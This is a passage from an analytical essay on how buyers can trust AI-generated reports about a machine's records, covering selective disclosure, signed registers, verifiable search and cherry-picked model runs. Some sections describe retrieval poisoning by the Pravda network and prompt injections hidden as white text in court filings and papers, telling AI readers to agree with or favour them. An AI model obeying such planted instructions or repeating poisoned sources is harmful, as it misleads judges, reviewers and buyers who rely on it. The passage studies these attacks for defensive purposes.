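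The model can also misread authentic records. In tests on lists of 50 transactions, the best small model always correctly reported whether a particular item was present but found the highest price only 83% of the time. Breckenridge and colleagues point out that ordinary code in a protected environment could attest to such facts instead. A buyer who wants to know how many inspections a machine failed should ask for a program that counts them.

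In this design, the user supplies the details of each request, so a seller can choose the search term. In one example credential, the program searched the user's email for "payroll", and the credential displays that word. A seller could search the service portal for "passed", and every record that reached the model would be authentic. The credential's designer decides whether the buyer sees the search term.

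Props similarly let users apply a filter that removes part of the data before the model reads it, but the recipient can see from the proof which filter they used. A buyer could approve a filter that removes customers' names but refuse one that removes failed inspections.

### Three passes out of ten

Suppose that a sound machine passes an inspection with probability 0.9 and a faulty one with probability 0.5, independently each time. The buyer and seller agree in advance on three inspections, and the machine passes all three. The buyer's belief that it is sound rises from 30% to

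0.3 × 0.9³ / (0.3 × 0.9³ + 0.7 × 0.5³) = 71%.

Now suppose that inspectors have examined the machine ten times, and that by custom a sales file holds three certificates. The seller picks three passes. A sound machine almost always has three to pick from, but so does a faulty one, with probability 1 − 56/1,024, or 94.5%. A buyer who knows all this believes the machine is sound with probability

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.945) = 31%.

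The certificates are just as genuine as before, and they carry almost no information. It doesn't take ten inspections to spoil the evidence, either.

| Inspections carried out | Sound machine has three passes | Faulty machine has three passes | Belief after seeing three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 12.5% | 71% |
| 4 | 95% | 31% | 57% |
| 5 | 99% | 50% | 46% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 95% | 31% |

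Two hidden inspections are enough to bring the buyer's estimate below 50%. A buyer who doesn't know about the other seven inspections and accepts the 71% figure buys 96% of the machines offered and loses an average of 0.36 per machine offered.

A buyer who sees all ten results should buy if the machine passed at least eight. That rule accepts 93% of sound machines and 5% of faulty ones, and the buyer's expected gain is 0.24, not far short of the 0.3 that perfect knowledge would bring. The seller also benefits, because a buyer who sees the whole record buys 32% of the time, while one who suspects that the seller picked three passes from ten never buys.

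### What a missing document tells the buyer

The 31% figure depends on the custom of showing three certificates. If the seller may show as many as it likes and the buyer knows there are ten results, showing only three passes is a very bad sign.

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the general argument in 1981. Suppose a seller can't forge documents, the buyer knows what evidence exists, and the price rises with the buyer's confidence. A seller whose machine passed all ten inspections shows all ten, because hiding any would lower the price. A buyer who sees fewer than ten passes can then infer that the machine failed at least once. A seller with nine passes therefore does best to show all nine, and the same reasoning applies to eight, seven and so on. In the end the buyer correctly treats every missing result as a failure.

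The argument is weaker when the seller cares only about making a sale at a fixed price. If the buyer will accept any six passes, a seller with nine has no reason to show more than six, so a seller with exactly six looks just as good. The buyer's belief after seeing six is 53%, which is enough for a sale, but the expected gain is only 0.04. If the buyer counts missing results as failures and insists on eight passes, the expected gain returns to 0.24.

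All of this requires the buyer to know what evidence exists. In 1985 Ronald Dye studied a receiver who doesn't know whether the sender has any. Suppose that the seller has one conclusive inspection result with probability e and otherwise has nothing, and that it can't prove it has nothing. It shows a good result and hides a bad one. After silence, the buyer's belief is

0.3(1 − e) / (0.3(1 − e) + 0.7).

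If half of sellers have a result, this comes to 18%. A seller hiding a bad result gets a price based on 18% rather than zero. Sellers who really have no result also get a lower price, since without the suspicion it would reflect 30%. When e is 90%, a buyer who sees no result is only 4% sure, so hiding a bad one raises the price very little. In 1988, Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon extended the analysis to show that senders disclose more as the receiver becomes surer that the senders are informed. If there is a range of possible results, sellers facing a surer buyer reveal some middling ones that they would otherwise have hidden.

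Dye's problem can also stop honest sellers from selling. Suppose that some machines have had only three inspections and the rest have had ten, and that the buyer sees three passing certificates in the file but can't tell how many inspections the machine had. The buyer will then buy only if at least 73% of machines had only three inspections. Below that share, a seller whose machine passed all three of its inspections can't sell it, even though its full record would justify a belief of 71%.

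The buyer doesn't necessarily need the missing documents to solve this problem. If the inspection company signs a statement that it holds ten results for this serial number, the buyer knows how many results exist and can treat any that the seller withholds as failures.

### Searching a fixed collection

Nobody can prove completeness unless someone fixes the contents of the collection. Suppose the manufacturer keeps a register of every inspection. Each night it arranges the records in a Merkle tree, like the one that lets a single signature cover many receipts, and signs the root together with the date. Changing, adding or removing any record would change the root.

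If the register sorts its records by serial number, the seller can prove that it has shown every record for machine 4471. It presents the unbroken run of records for that machine, plus the record on either side, which belong to machines 4470 and 4472. The buyer checks that the hashes lead to the signed root. For a register of a million records, this takes about 20 extra hashes at each end of the run. The proof misses any record for 4471 that the register has filed in the wrong place, so an auditor with access to the whole list should check its order.

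AI systems often search by meaning instead. They turn each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have vectors close together. They then fetch the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. Whoever runs the search could quietly skip a record. Comparing the question with every vector always finds the nearest ones, but Qiu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *V3DB*, consider a zero-knowledge proof of such a search impractical. The work grows with the number of vectors times their length, which is 128 million for a million vectors of 128 numbers each. Researchers have therefore concentrated on proving approximate searches, which examine only part of the collection.

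V3DB groups the vectors into clusters and searches only the clusters nearest to the question, so it can miss relevant records in the others. The provider publishes a commitment to each version of the collection and produces a proof only when someone challenges a result. Proofs take milliseconds to check, and the system generates them up to 22 times as fast as a more direct design that Qiu and colleagues built for comparison.

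*Atlas* (Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues, 2026) produces proofs for a more accurate kind of search, which follows links between similar items and gets closer to the question at each step. On a server with a 96-core processor, a proof took 0.8 seconds for a collection of a million vectors and 2.0 seconds for 100 million. Proving time depends mainly on the number of steps in the search and the number of candidates it keeps, so it grows slowly with the size of the collection. The proof for a million vectors is 16.5 kilobytes, and a client can check it in 40 milliseconds.

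Such a proof shows that an agreed search ran correctly on a committed index, but not that the search found the true nearest matches. On every data set that Avramov and colleagues tested, the search found the nearest item for more than 90% of questions under at least one practical setting. The proof is still valid when the search misses the nearest item.

A provider could also cause a miss deliberately. The search reaches a record only through links from other records, so a provider could hide a failed inspection from every search by leaving it in the collection with no links to it. Avramov and colleagues treat the soundness of the index as a separate problem that they say existing techniques can address. Both systems also start from vectors, so neither proves that a vector reflects the text it represents.

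Even a perfect search returns only as many records as the user requests. If the machine has ten inspections and the search returns three, the model receives only three. If the question was "Which inspections did machine 4471 pass?", those three will probably be passes. Proofs of search protect a client against a dishonest search provider, but they protect a buyer much less when the seller writes the question.

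### Reading the whole file

For a single machine, it may be easier to have the model read everything. Duddu and He's system, the Trusted Model Environment, has a mode that does this, though its purpose is to hide which records are relevant from anyone watching the computer's memory. The model reads every record in a fixed order and writes a short note on anything that bears on the question. It then answers from the notes. The hardware signs a hash of the scanned records:

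σ_obl = Sign(H(scanned records), nonce).

Because the whole database sits in protected memory, the server's operator can't make the program skip a record.

The scan takes between 1.9 and 3.2 seconds per record, depending on the model, so a file of 40 records would take one to two minutes, a delay that wouldn't matter in the sale of an industrial machine. For 100,000 records, the scan would take two to four days, and Duddu and He describe databases larger than that as out of reach. They tested the effect of size only on databases of 10 to 80 records. Reading every record also doesn't ensure that the model uses them well. On questions that required facts from several passages, the answers scored between 0.62 and 0.67 out of 1 for overlap with the correct answers. Larger models would probably do better.

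The buyer also has to know what the database should have contained. As with a private system prompt, Duddu and He rely on the owner to publish a commitment. If the owner is the seller, it can delete the failed inspections, commit to the remaining records and obtain a valid signature for a full scan of an incomplete file. The measured program should therefore compare the records with a root that the register has signed. The root fixes which records exist, and the full scan shows that the model read them all.

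### Who defines the collection

A seller who already knows the results could choose "all inspections by Firm A" because the machine failed Firm B's inspection. The buyer should therefore define the collection, or leave it to an institution with no interest in the sale, such as a trade association. The definition has to specify the machine, the inspectors and the period.

The register's operator decides what enters the collection, so the buyer has to trust it to record every result. Signed roots help a little, because if the operator deletes a failed inspection after signing, anyone who kept the earlier version can show that the record has disappeared. Signed roots don't help if the operator never entered the inspection.

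The cut-off date matters just as much. Suppose the machine fails an inspection on 20 March and the seller prepares its report in April using the root from 1 March. Every hash and signature will be correct, but the report will omit the failure. A seller who can choose among dated roots will pick the most flattering, as it would with registered prompts. V3DB doesn't establish which version of a collection is current. Qiu and colleagues leave that to the application and suggest signed bulletins or public logs. A public log would also stop the operator from showing different roots to different buyers.

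The buyer can require the newest root available on the date of the report, but records take time to arrive. If inspectors have ten days to file their results, the root of 1 April may be missing results from inspections after 22 March. The buyer should either accept that gap or wait for a later root.

A register can support a proof of completeness because its operator has fixed a list, so the buyer only has to check that the model read everything on it. There is no such list of everything the seller knows. A mechanic may have mentioned a crack by phone, or a friend may have tested the machine and written nothing down. The seller can prove that it has a document by showing it, but can't prove that it has no others. For anything outside the register, the buyer is still in the position Dye described.

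Wider registers reduce what the seller can hide. A register could require inspectors to enter each appointment before they see the machine, so that a missing result would be as visible as a failed one. Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance for much the same reason. But this works only for inspectors who take part, and a seller can still pay someone else for a private test. To cover what the seller learns from private tests, the buyer needs a contract in which the seller declares that it knows of no other faults and pays if the declaration proves false.

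## Sources shaped before anyone signs them

A buyer with a complete set of signed inspection records knows that the seller hasn't forged or withheld any of them. But the seller may have affected what the inspectors saw or chosen which inspections took place. Outsiders can also shape an AI system's sources by publishing pages for it to retrieve.

### A signed record and a fact

To check a signature, the buyer's software computes whether it matches the document and the signer's public key. The machine's condition isn't an input to this computation, so it can't affect the result. If a certificate says "passed", a valid signature shows that someone with the inspection company's key signed that word, but not that the machine is sound.

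By Bayes' rule, the certificate multiplies the odds that the machine is sound by

P(signed pass | sound) / P(signed pass | faulty).

Both probabilities depend on how the company inspects machines and on what the seller does before the inspector arrives. The signature only rules out a certificate signed by someone without the key.

In the earlier example, a sound machine passes each inspection with probability 0.9 and a faulty one with probability 0.5, so after three passes out of three the buyer is 71% sure the machine is sound. But some sellers might use a temporary fix that lets a faulty machine pass as often as a sound one. If they use it on more than 31% of faulty machines, the buyer is less than 50% sure after three passes. This can happen even when the inspector is honest, the certificates are genuine and the register is complete.

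More signatures don't establish that an inspection certificate is true. A supervisor can sign a statement that the inspection was careful, but the buyer then needs a reason to believe the supervisor. Eventually the buyer has to trust a person or an instrument on other grounds, for instance because the inspection company would owe damages for a false certificate. A signature helps the buyer claim those damages, since the company can't easily deny having issued the certificate.

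### Pages planted for chatbots

The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites, republishes false claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Hardly anyone visits the sites, but they use search-engine optimisation to appear in the results that chatbots draw on. In early 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 34% of 450 answers, debunked it in 48% and gave no information in 18%, according to the Dutch technology site Tweakers in *Russisch netwerk kan AI-chatbots beïnvloeden met nepnieuws*.

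The network's own effect was probably smaller than 34%. The network publishes no original material, according to Digi24's *Cele mai populare chatbot-uri de inteligență artificială din lume sunt infectate*, so a chatbot could have picked up the same claims elsewhere. Only 56 of the 450 answers linked to its articles, and Tweakers notes that some of those answers debunked the claim. Measuring the effect would require asking the same chatbots the same questions with the network's pages removed.

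Mezha's *ChatGPT, Meta AI та інші чат-боти брешуть вдвічі частіше* describes a later NewsGuard audit from 2025, in which ten chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. Rates ranged from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's Pi. A NewsGuard editor attributed the increase to chatbots searching the web for questions they would once have declined to answer.

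NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026) reported that chatbots debunked false narratives from China, Iran and Russia about three-quarters of the time. They did better than ordinary search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. The questions differed from those in the earlier audits, so the results don't show that chatbots have improved. NewsGuard also helped write NPR's questions and supplied the fact-checks, so none of these tests is independent of the company.

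The network's operators act as senders here, but they control only some of the inputs. A technology company runs the model, and the reader types the question. A receipt would correctly show that the model had read a Pravda page, and a proof of origin that the page came from a Pravda website.

A seller could try the same thing on a small scale by posting praise for one type of machine on several websites. This might work better than political propaganda, because the model may find few honest pages about an uncommon machine.

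### Instructions hidden in documents

In July 2026 Matthew Elliott, who was suing a healthcare company in a Connecticut court without a lawyer, filed a motion containing tiny white text on the white page. The text instructed any AI model reading the motion to agree with it. According to Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026), the judge noticed odd blank spaces while reviewing the case on paper. He ordered Elliott to explain himself, and Elliott hid more messages in his next filings.

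On 6 August the judge withdrew Elliott's right to file electronically. Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*, quotes the decision at length. The court doesn't use AI to review filings, so the hidden text had no effect on any ruling, but the judge punished the attempt. Elliott said he had been auditing the court's AI systems, but the judge did not believe him.

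In this case the sender wrote a document and left the reader to run the AI system. The reader in such a case could be a judge or an opposing lawyer. Harris Beach Murtha points out that opposing lawyers now routinely put incoming documents through AI tools, and a hidden instruction could slant the summary they get.

Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One* reports that in May 2026 a Brazilian labour court found that two lawyers had hidden an instruction in their filing. The instruction told the court's AI system, which read filings, to treat theirs lightly and not to challenge the attached documents. The system flagged the passage before the model processed it, and the court fined the lawyers 10% of the amount in dispute, about US$16,000. In 2025, some researchers hid similar text in scientific papers, asking for favourable reviews in case a referee used AI.

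There is little evidence on how often hidden instructions work. The news site 404 Media gave Elliott's motion to ChatGPT and asked for a ruling, according to The Insider's *Житель Коннектикута (США) спрятал в судебных документах невидимые инструкции для ИИ*. ChatGPT ruled against the motion. When asked about the hidden text, it replied that it had noticed and ignored the instructions, and that they gave reason to doubt Elliott's good faith. Masnick and Moody report in *prompt injection* that in lawyers' own tests, some models caught such text and others did not.

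A receipt offers the buyer little protection against this. If the seller hides an instruction in a service record, the hash of the file covers the hidden text too, so the receipt matches a document that looks clean on the buyer's screen. The measured program could instead hash the text it extracts from the file, and the buyer could read that text. The program could also convert each page to an image and give the model only what a person would see. This should remove white text, but perhaps not very pale text. Elliott said similarly of his own sanction that light-grey text could still survive on paper that the court then scans.

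### Choosing what not to learn

A seller who can't forge anything or hide instructions can still avoid learning too much. *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) models a sender and a receiver who start with the same belief about whether a state is good or bad. The sender can learn about the state secretly and at no cost, and is never worse off when the receiver is more optimistic. What the sender learns determines which messages it may send.

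Suppose the seller bought the machine at an auction and, like the buyer, knows only that 30% of such machines are sound. The seller can privately commission any inspection it likes. A trade association certifies the machine if the seller's findings make it at least 50% likely to be sound. The seller can also choose not to show any findings.

If the buyer expected a thorough inspection and took the certificate to mean 90%, the seller could secretly commission a laxer inspection, still qualify for the certificate and sell more machines. The buyer foresees this and assumes the minimum, 50%. The seller's best choice is then an inspection that passes every sound machine and 3/7 of faulty ones. The seller gets the same result as it would from strategic commitment, even though it made no promise and hid none of its findings.

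Raising the standard for the certificate changes what the seller chooses to learn.

| Certificate requires the machine to be sound with probability | Machines sold | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 60% | 0 |
| 75% | 40% | 0.20 |
| 90% | 33% | 0.27 |
| 100% | 30% | 0.30 |

In the first row, the seller can't prove anything good enough to make a sale. The buyer assumes 40% after seeing the certificate and declines, so the seller might as well learn nothing. In the other rows, the buyer is right to assume the worst that the certificate allows. Escudé proves that this holds generally if the sender can prove something that improves on its starting position even under the most sceptical interpretation. The receiver then learns everything the sender has discovered. In an earlier version of the paper, *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, Escudé (2024) writes that the sender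 can then influence the receiver only by choosing to "remain selectively ignorant".

Stricter certificates can also benefit a sender who gains more from a very confident receiver. In Escudé's example, the receiver starts with a belief of 25%. The sender earns 1 if the receiver's final belief is between 40% and 80%, and 3 if it is at least 80%. With only a 50% certificate available, the sender earns 0.5 on average. Adding a 90% certificate raises this to 0.83, because the sender can now prove a result that earns 3.

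In the model, the buyer does best by accepting only proof of certainty, because the seller then learns everything in the hope of obtaining it. Real inspections can't provide certainty, so the buyer should accept only the strictest certificate that a good inspection could support, and should announce this before the seller commissions one. The model also assumes that the certificate reflects everything the seller has learned. If it reflects only one inspection, the seller can commission several and show the best result, so the buyer still needs a complete register of inspections. Even a complete register won't show what a stricter inspection would have found if nobody carried one out.

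### Reading records that sellers can alter

When sellers can alter records at a cost, the buyer can respond with the stricter pass mark from Perez-Richet and Skreta's model, described earlier.

Suppose that a machine's condition is a score between −1 and 1, the buyer wants any machine that scores above 0, and a sale is worth 1 to the seller. Raising the recorded score by x costs the seller 2x. If the buyer believed the records and set the pass mark at 0, sellers would falsify records for machines with true scores as low as −0.5. If the buyer sets the pass mark at 0.5 instead, a seller whose machine has a true score of 0.2 spends 0.6 to reach it and still profits. A seller whose machine has a true score below 0 would have to spend more than the sale is worth, so they don't try. The buyer gets every machine with a true score above 0 and no others, even though many of the records are false,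 and knows that a recorded score of 0.5 means a true score between 0 and 0.5.

This requires the buyer to know what falsification costs. If it costs only half as much as the buyer thinks, machines with scores as low as −0.5 will pass again.

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2021) studies a receiver who can't tell how skilled each sender is at altering data. In the machine example, the buyer offers a price βx + β₀, where x is the value shown in the records and β is the weight the buyer gives it. A higher β makes inflating the records more profitable, so the seller inflates them in proportion to β and to its own skill. If all sellers were equally skilled, the buyer could subtract the inflation.

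As an example, suppose that at full weight (β = 1) inflation would vary between sellers as much as true value does, and independently of it. If the buyer chooses the best β₀ for each weight, the average squared pricing error, as a fraction of the variance in true value, is

L(β) = (1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first term is the error from giving true differences too little weight. The second is the error from inflation, which has variance proportional to β² and enters the price with weight β.

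If the buyer gives the records full weight, the error is 1, no better than ignoring them and paying every seller the average price. A buyer who keeps re-estimating the weight from the latest sales settles at 0.68, with an error of 0.32. The best weight is 0.59, with an error of 0.29. Sellers inflate their records less at that weight, which would seem to justify raising it to 0.74. The buyer has to commit to 0.59, because sellers who expect the increase will inflate their records more.

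Frankel and Kartik prove that, if prices and inflation follow linear rules, the best weight is lower than the one a buyer would reach by repeated re-estimation. Another of their examples is websites that optimise their pages for search engines. An AI search service could similarly give less weight to features that a website can easily change, such as repeated keywords.

### Evidence outside the seller's control

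The buyer can look for evidence that the seller couldn't easily influence, instead of discounting doubtful records. Several sources help if their errors are independent. Three separate inspections that the machine passed leave the buyer 71% sure, but only 44% sure if the three reports all copy one inspection. All three reports could have valid signatures in either case. The Pravda network's sites look independent but repeat the same material.

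If the manufacturer seals a vibration sensor into the machine and the sensor signs each reading, the seller can't edit the readings. But the seller may still be able to change what the sensor measures, for example by running the machine without a load. A second sensor that records the load would expose this. Perez-Richet and Skreta find that a test that can detect falsification in this way should give a good result less credit the more falsification it detects. In a 2020 draft, they showed that a receiver who can observe how the agent falsifies gets at least half the payoff they would get with full information.

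Monitoring can also change how the seller behaves. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) models an employer who tests a worker on probation and can't commit to future decisions. If the tests are too informative, a bad worker finds it worthwhile to imitate a good one and the employer learns nothing from the tests, so the employer has to limit how intensively it tests. Similarly, a buyer who rents the machine for a trial should expect the seller to look after it unusually well until the trial ends.

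Random selection makes the seller's preparation harder. Suppose the machine has 20 bearings, five of them worn, and the inspector will examine four. If the seller knows which four, it can disguise any worn ones among them. If the buyer picks the four at random after the seller has lost access to the machine, the inspector finds at least one worn bearing 72% of the time. Examining eight raises this to 95%. But if only one bearing is worn, examining four finds it 20% of the time.

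Adding randomness doesn't always help, though. Qiu and Shan (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Test Design*, study a candidate who has to pass two tests, and a tester whose first priority is never to accept someone unqualified. A random order makes faking harder, because the candidate can't prepare for one test at a time. But if candidates can only fake, the best method is a fixed order with stricter tests. Strict tests are needed either way to keep out unqualified candidates, but they also reject some qualified ones. A fixed order is easier to pass, which makes up for part of that loss. If candidates can only improve themselves, giving both tests at once at the true standard works best. A buyer's choice of tests should therefore depend on whether the seller is more likely to replace a worn bearing or disguise it.

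The buyer can also look for records made before the seller planned to sell. A maintenance log whose hash appeared in a public register in 2024 must have existed by then. An owner who kept the log to look after the machine had little reason to make the machine look better than it was, though the owner may have exaggerated faults to support a warranty claim. As with registered prompts, the register has to show how many logs each owner submitted, in case an owner submits two and later presents the better one. A log from 2024 also can't show how much the bearings have worn since.

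## Who asks the question, and which answers are shown

A seller who asks the model a question and decides whether the buyer sees the answer can influence the report without altering any documents, even when the file is complete and the inspections were strict.

### Typing the question or forwarding the answer

The buyer can type the question and send it with a nonce over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected environment. The buyer then knows the wording, can check it against the receipt, and can ask again or ask something else. The seller may still have written the system prompt and supplied the file.

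A seller who forwards a finished report controlled the whole conversation that produced it. The seller can ask a leading question, such as "Given the recent overhaul, is there any reason not to buy this machine?" The seller can also argue with the model for ten turns, ask for a one-paragraph recommendation once the model agrees, and forward only the last exchange. Researchers have begun to test models with this kind of pressure. For example, *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) uses follow-up messages that GPT-5 wrote based on research on persuasion, including one that suggests a different answer.

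Stored memory can have the same effect less visibly. If the service keeps notes from past conversations, the seller may have built up a profile that includes "This user finds lists of minor faults unhelpful." The seller also chooses when to ask, such as just after an overhaul or just before an inspection result arrives. If the buyer accepts any of three recent models, the seller can try all three.

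The table shows which of these choices the buyer could discover from a receipt. A choice counts as exposed if the seller has to disclose the relevant text for the hashes to match.

| The seller's choice | Receipt covers the last question and answer | Receipt covers the whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| A leading question | Exposed | Exposed |
| Earlier turns left out of the excerpt | Hidden | Exposed |
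| Stored notes or a user profile | Hidden | Exposed, if the program adds them before hashing |
| The moment of asking | Hidden | Hidden, except for a date |
| Other conversations about the same machine | Hidden | Hidden |

Exposing the text helps only if the buyer reads it and recognises the problem. The date is also weak evidence, since it doesn't show why the seller chose that day. A buyer can remove most of the seller's choice of timing by issuing a nonce and demanding the report within an hour.

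The last row is the hardest to deal with. A seller who dislikes the model's fourth reply can go back to the third turn and continue differently. Linking each receipt to the previous one wouldn't reveal this, because two receipts can link to the same earlier one and the buyer sees only one of the two.

### The best of twenty runs

The seller doesn't need to change a word to get another answer, because at a temperature above zero the model may answer differently each time. Suppose that one run favours a sound machine with probability 0.6 and a faulty one with probability 0.1. After a single favourable answer, the buyer's belief that the machine is sound is

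0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 72%.

If the seller makes k runs in private and shows a favourable answer whenever it gets one, the belief should instead be

0.3(1 − 0.4ᵏ) / (0.3(1 − 0.4ᵏ) + 0.7(1 − 0.9ᵏ)).

| Private runs | Sound machine gets a favourable answer | Faulty machine gets one | Belief after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10% | 72% |
| 2 | 84% | 19% | 65% |
| 5 | 99% | 41% | 51% |
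| 6 | almost 100% | 47% | 48% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 88% | 33% |

Six runs are enough to make the answer useless to the buyer. After twenty runs, the answer raises the initial 30% by only three percentage points. A buyer who believes 72% when the seller has made twenty runs loses an average of 0.31 per machine offered.

The buyer needs to know how many answers the seller had to choose from, and a valid receipt for the chosen run doesn't show this. Everything in the receipt is true, and the model, prompt, file and settings are the same in all twenty receipts. Each AIR receipt has a unique identifier, which lets a verifier reject a receipt it has seen before, but each of the twenty runs gets its own identifier, so this check doesn't reveal the other nineteen.

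The runs do harm only because the seller hides them. A buyer who saw all twenty answers should buy if at least seven were favourable. With that rule, the buyer would accept 99% of sound machines and 0.2% of faulty ones, and would gain almost the maximum of 0.3.

This last figure is too optimistic because it depends on each run being independent evidence about the machine. The model reads the same file every time, and if it misreads a vibration log once, it will probably do so again. In the extreme case, it always gives the same answer to the same file, so 10% of faulty machines always get a favourable answer and the rest never do. The seller then gains nothing by repeating an identical request, and would have to change the wording or the order of the documents to get a new answer.

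### Limiting hidden runs

A nonce doesn't limit repetition by itself, since the seller can put the same nonce into twenty requests. The program has to keep a record of used nonces and reject any repeats, but restarting it erases that record. If the program creates a new signing key whenever it starts, the buyer can first choose an environment, check its attestation and note the public key, then accept only a receipt signed with that key. A restarted program, or a second copy elsewhere, would have a different key. The seller could still restart the program after an unfavourable answer and blame a power cut, so the buyer should be wary of requests to start again.

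Allowing only one answer per nonce protects a single buyer better than it protects the market. If twenty buyers each issue a nonce in turn, a faulty machine has an 88% chance of giving at least one of them a favourable answer. Only 33% of the machines that eventually sell this way are sound. A buyer therefore needs to know how many others have already asked about the same machine.

If the program fixed the random seed, the number from which the software derives its random choices, the same request would usually produce the same answer, but adding a space to the question could change it. If the model's weights are public, the seller can find a favourable wording on its own computer and then make a single attested run. The program could instead take its seed from a public draw, such as a lottery, held after the seller has registered a hash of the request. Rehearsing would then be much less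 useful, but the seller could still register twenty slightly different requests before the draw. Production hardware also doesn't reproduce answers exactly, so repeating a run with the same seed might occasionally give the seller a different answer.

A counter could directly show how many runs took place. AIR receipts have a sequence number, but it resets when the program restarts, and Tsyrulnikov warns verifiers not to treat it as evidence of freshness. A useful counter would count runs for one serial number across every copy of the program. An outside service would probably have to keep the count, because a seller who controls the disk could restore an older value.

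With such a counter, the buyer can assume that every answer the seller hasn't shown was unfavourable. The buyer is then 72% sure that the machine is sound if the favourable answer is numbered 1, 53% sure if it is numbered 2, and only 34% sure if it is numbered 3. The buyer should accept a favourable answer numbered 1 or 2. Doing so gains the buyer 0.12 on average, slightly more than the 0.11 from allowing a single run.

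The buyer could also require the seller to show every earlier run along with the one it relies on. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (Lou, 2023) studies a sender who faces a rule of this kind but can still stop when the evidence looks good. In the machine example, if runs are independent and unlimited, a seller who stops as soon as the buyer is at least 50% sure sells every sound machine but only about 22% of faulty ones. The buyer gains 0.14. Stopping early harms the buyer less than hiding runs because the buyer sees the earlier unfavourable answers.

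Registration can make the count complete. The program encrypts each answer and gives the seller only its hash. The seller has to enter the hash in a public register under the machine's serial number before the program releases the answer. The seller can still run the program without registering, but it can't read the results, so it can't choose which to show. If there is only one buyer, the program can encrypt the answer so that only the buyer can read it. A seller who knows the machine is faulty may still refuse to run the model, so the buyer should treat a refusal as a possible sign of a fault.

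Charging for each run would also discourage repetition. If a sale is worth 1 to the seller, another run is worth at most 0.1 for a faulty machine and 0.6 for a sound one, so any charge between those amounts would deter only sellers of faulty machines. On a profit of $5,000, however, the charge would have to exceed $500, and someone other than the seller would have to collect it.

### Why a log can't show a missing receipt

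A public log records receipts in a fixed order and makes later deletion detectable. If the seller makes twenty runs and submits one receipt, the log contains the same thing as if the seller had made only one run, so the buyer cannot use the log to tell the two cases apart.

Tsyrulnikov makes this point about SCITT, an IETF framework for such logs, and lists four measures that could be added: mandatory submission, counters that only go up, a manifest for each session, and clients that insist on proof of inclusion. Each covers part of the problem. Mandatory submission requires a way to detect violations. A counter reveals a gap if the seller submits receipts 1 and 3, but not if it submits the first five and withholds the next fifteen. A manifest lists everything a session produced, but the seller can leave out whole sessions. A buyer who insists on proof of inclusion learns that the receipt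 in hand is in the log, but the seller would have logged that receipt anyway.

The registration scheme is different because the entry comes before the seller can read the answer. An unfavourable answer therefore leaves the same trace as a favourable one.

### When the seller can adapt to hidden runs

So far, the model's error rates have been held fixed. A seller who writes the prompt can change them, and two recent papers show that hidden tests may then leave the seller no worse off than under full strategic commitment, where it sells 60% of its machines.

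In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026), all tests are private. The sender designs them, runs as many as it can, and chooses which results to show. It can't forge a result, and when it shows one, the receiver also sees the test's design. The receiver doesn't know how many tests the sender could run.

The sender compensates by using a stricter test. Suppose half of sellers can run a prompt only once and the other half can run it twenty times. They all use a prompt that recommends every sound machine and, on each run, 7.4% of faulty ones. Sellers with one run get recommendations for 7.4% of their faulty machines, and those with twenty runs get them for 78%. On average, 3/7 of faulty machines get a recommendation, so a buyer who sees one is exactly 50% sure the machine is sound, and buys. The buyer declines if the seller shows a result from any other prompt, which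 keeps sellers from using a laxer one.

This becomes fragile when sellers can afford many runs. If every seller could make 1,000 runs, the buyer would act on a recommendation only if the prompt recommended a faulty machine at most about once in 1,800 runs. At twice that rate, sellers would get recommendations for two-thirds of faulty machines, and the buyer would decline. An auditor who tested the prompt on 1,000 faulty machines could hardly tell the two rates apart.

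In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) model a sender who, after a public first test, may run more tests in secret and show only some of the results. They have drug companies in mind, which must register some trials but can run others later. They cite a study of 4,209 trials in which companies and other sponsors had reported results on time for only 41%. They also cite legal filings showing that GSK concealed evidence that its antidepressant Paxil could cause suicidal thoughts in teenagers.

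If the receiver knows how many extra tests the sender can run, secrecy does no harm. A sender who can run exactly five can choose five tests certain to be uninformative and show all the results, proving that it has hidden none. This would be hard to do with an AI model, because a seller can nearly always run it again.

If the receiver doesn't know the number, the outcome depends on whether another test could improve on a good result. In the machine example it can't, because a buyer who is 50% sure already buys. Suppose the buyer can also offer a low price, which earns the seller 2, or a high price, which earns the seller 3. The buyer offers the low price when at least one-third sure and the high price when at least two-thirds sure. Under full commitment, the seller's best test leaves the buyer one-third sure 90% of the time and reveals a fault the other 10%, so the seller earns 1.8 on average.

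Without commitment, a seller who gets the lukewarm result has a reason to run a conclusive test in secret and show it only if the machine is sound. Buyers expect this, so they take a lukewarm result with nothing after it as a sign that the conclusive test went badly. Their belief that the machine is sound drops below one-third, and they decline to buy. Dai and colleagues show that the seller then earns less than 1.8 in every equilibrium, even if the seller is equally likely to have one extra test or none.

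Under Arieli and Stewart's main theorem, the seller can still earn 1.8 here. The results differ because the papers allow different responses to surprises. In the equilibrium behind that theorem, a buyer who receives unexpected proof that the machine is sound may conclude that it is faulty. Dai and colleagues require the buyer to accept the proof. Arieli and Stewart also work out a version with this requirement. In that version, if the seller's payoff doesn't depend on whether the machine is sound, their condition matches that of Dai and colleagues.

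| Situation | Can the seller keep its full commitment payoff? |
|---|---|
| The buyer knows how many extra tests the seller can run | Yes, in every equilibrium |
| The buyer doesn't know, but no further test could improve on a good result | Yes, in at least one equilibrium |
| The buyer is unsure among many possible numbers, and a further test could improve on a good result | Not always, if the buyer has to accept proof |
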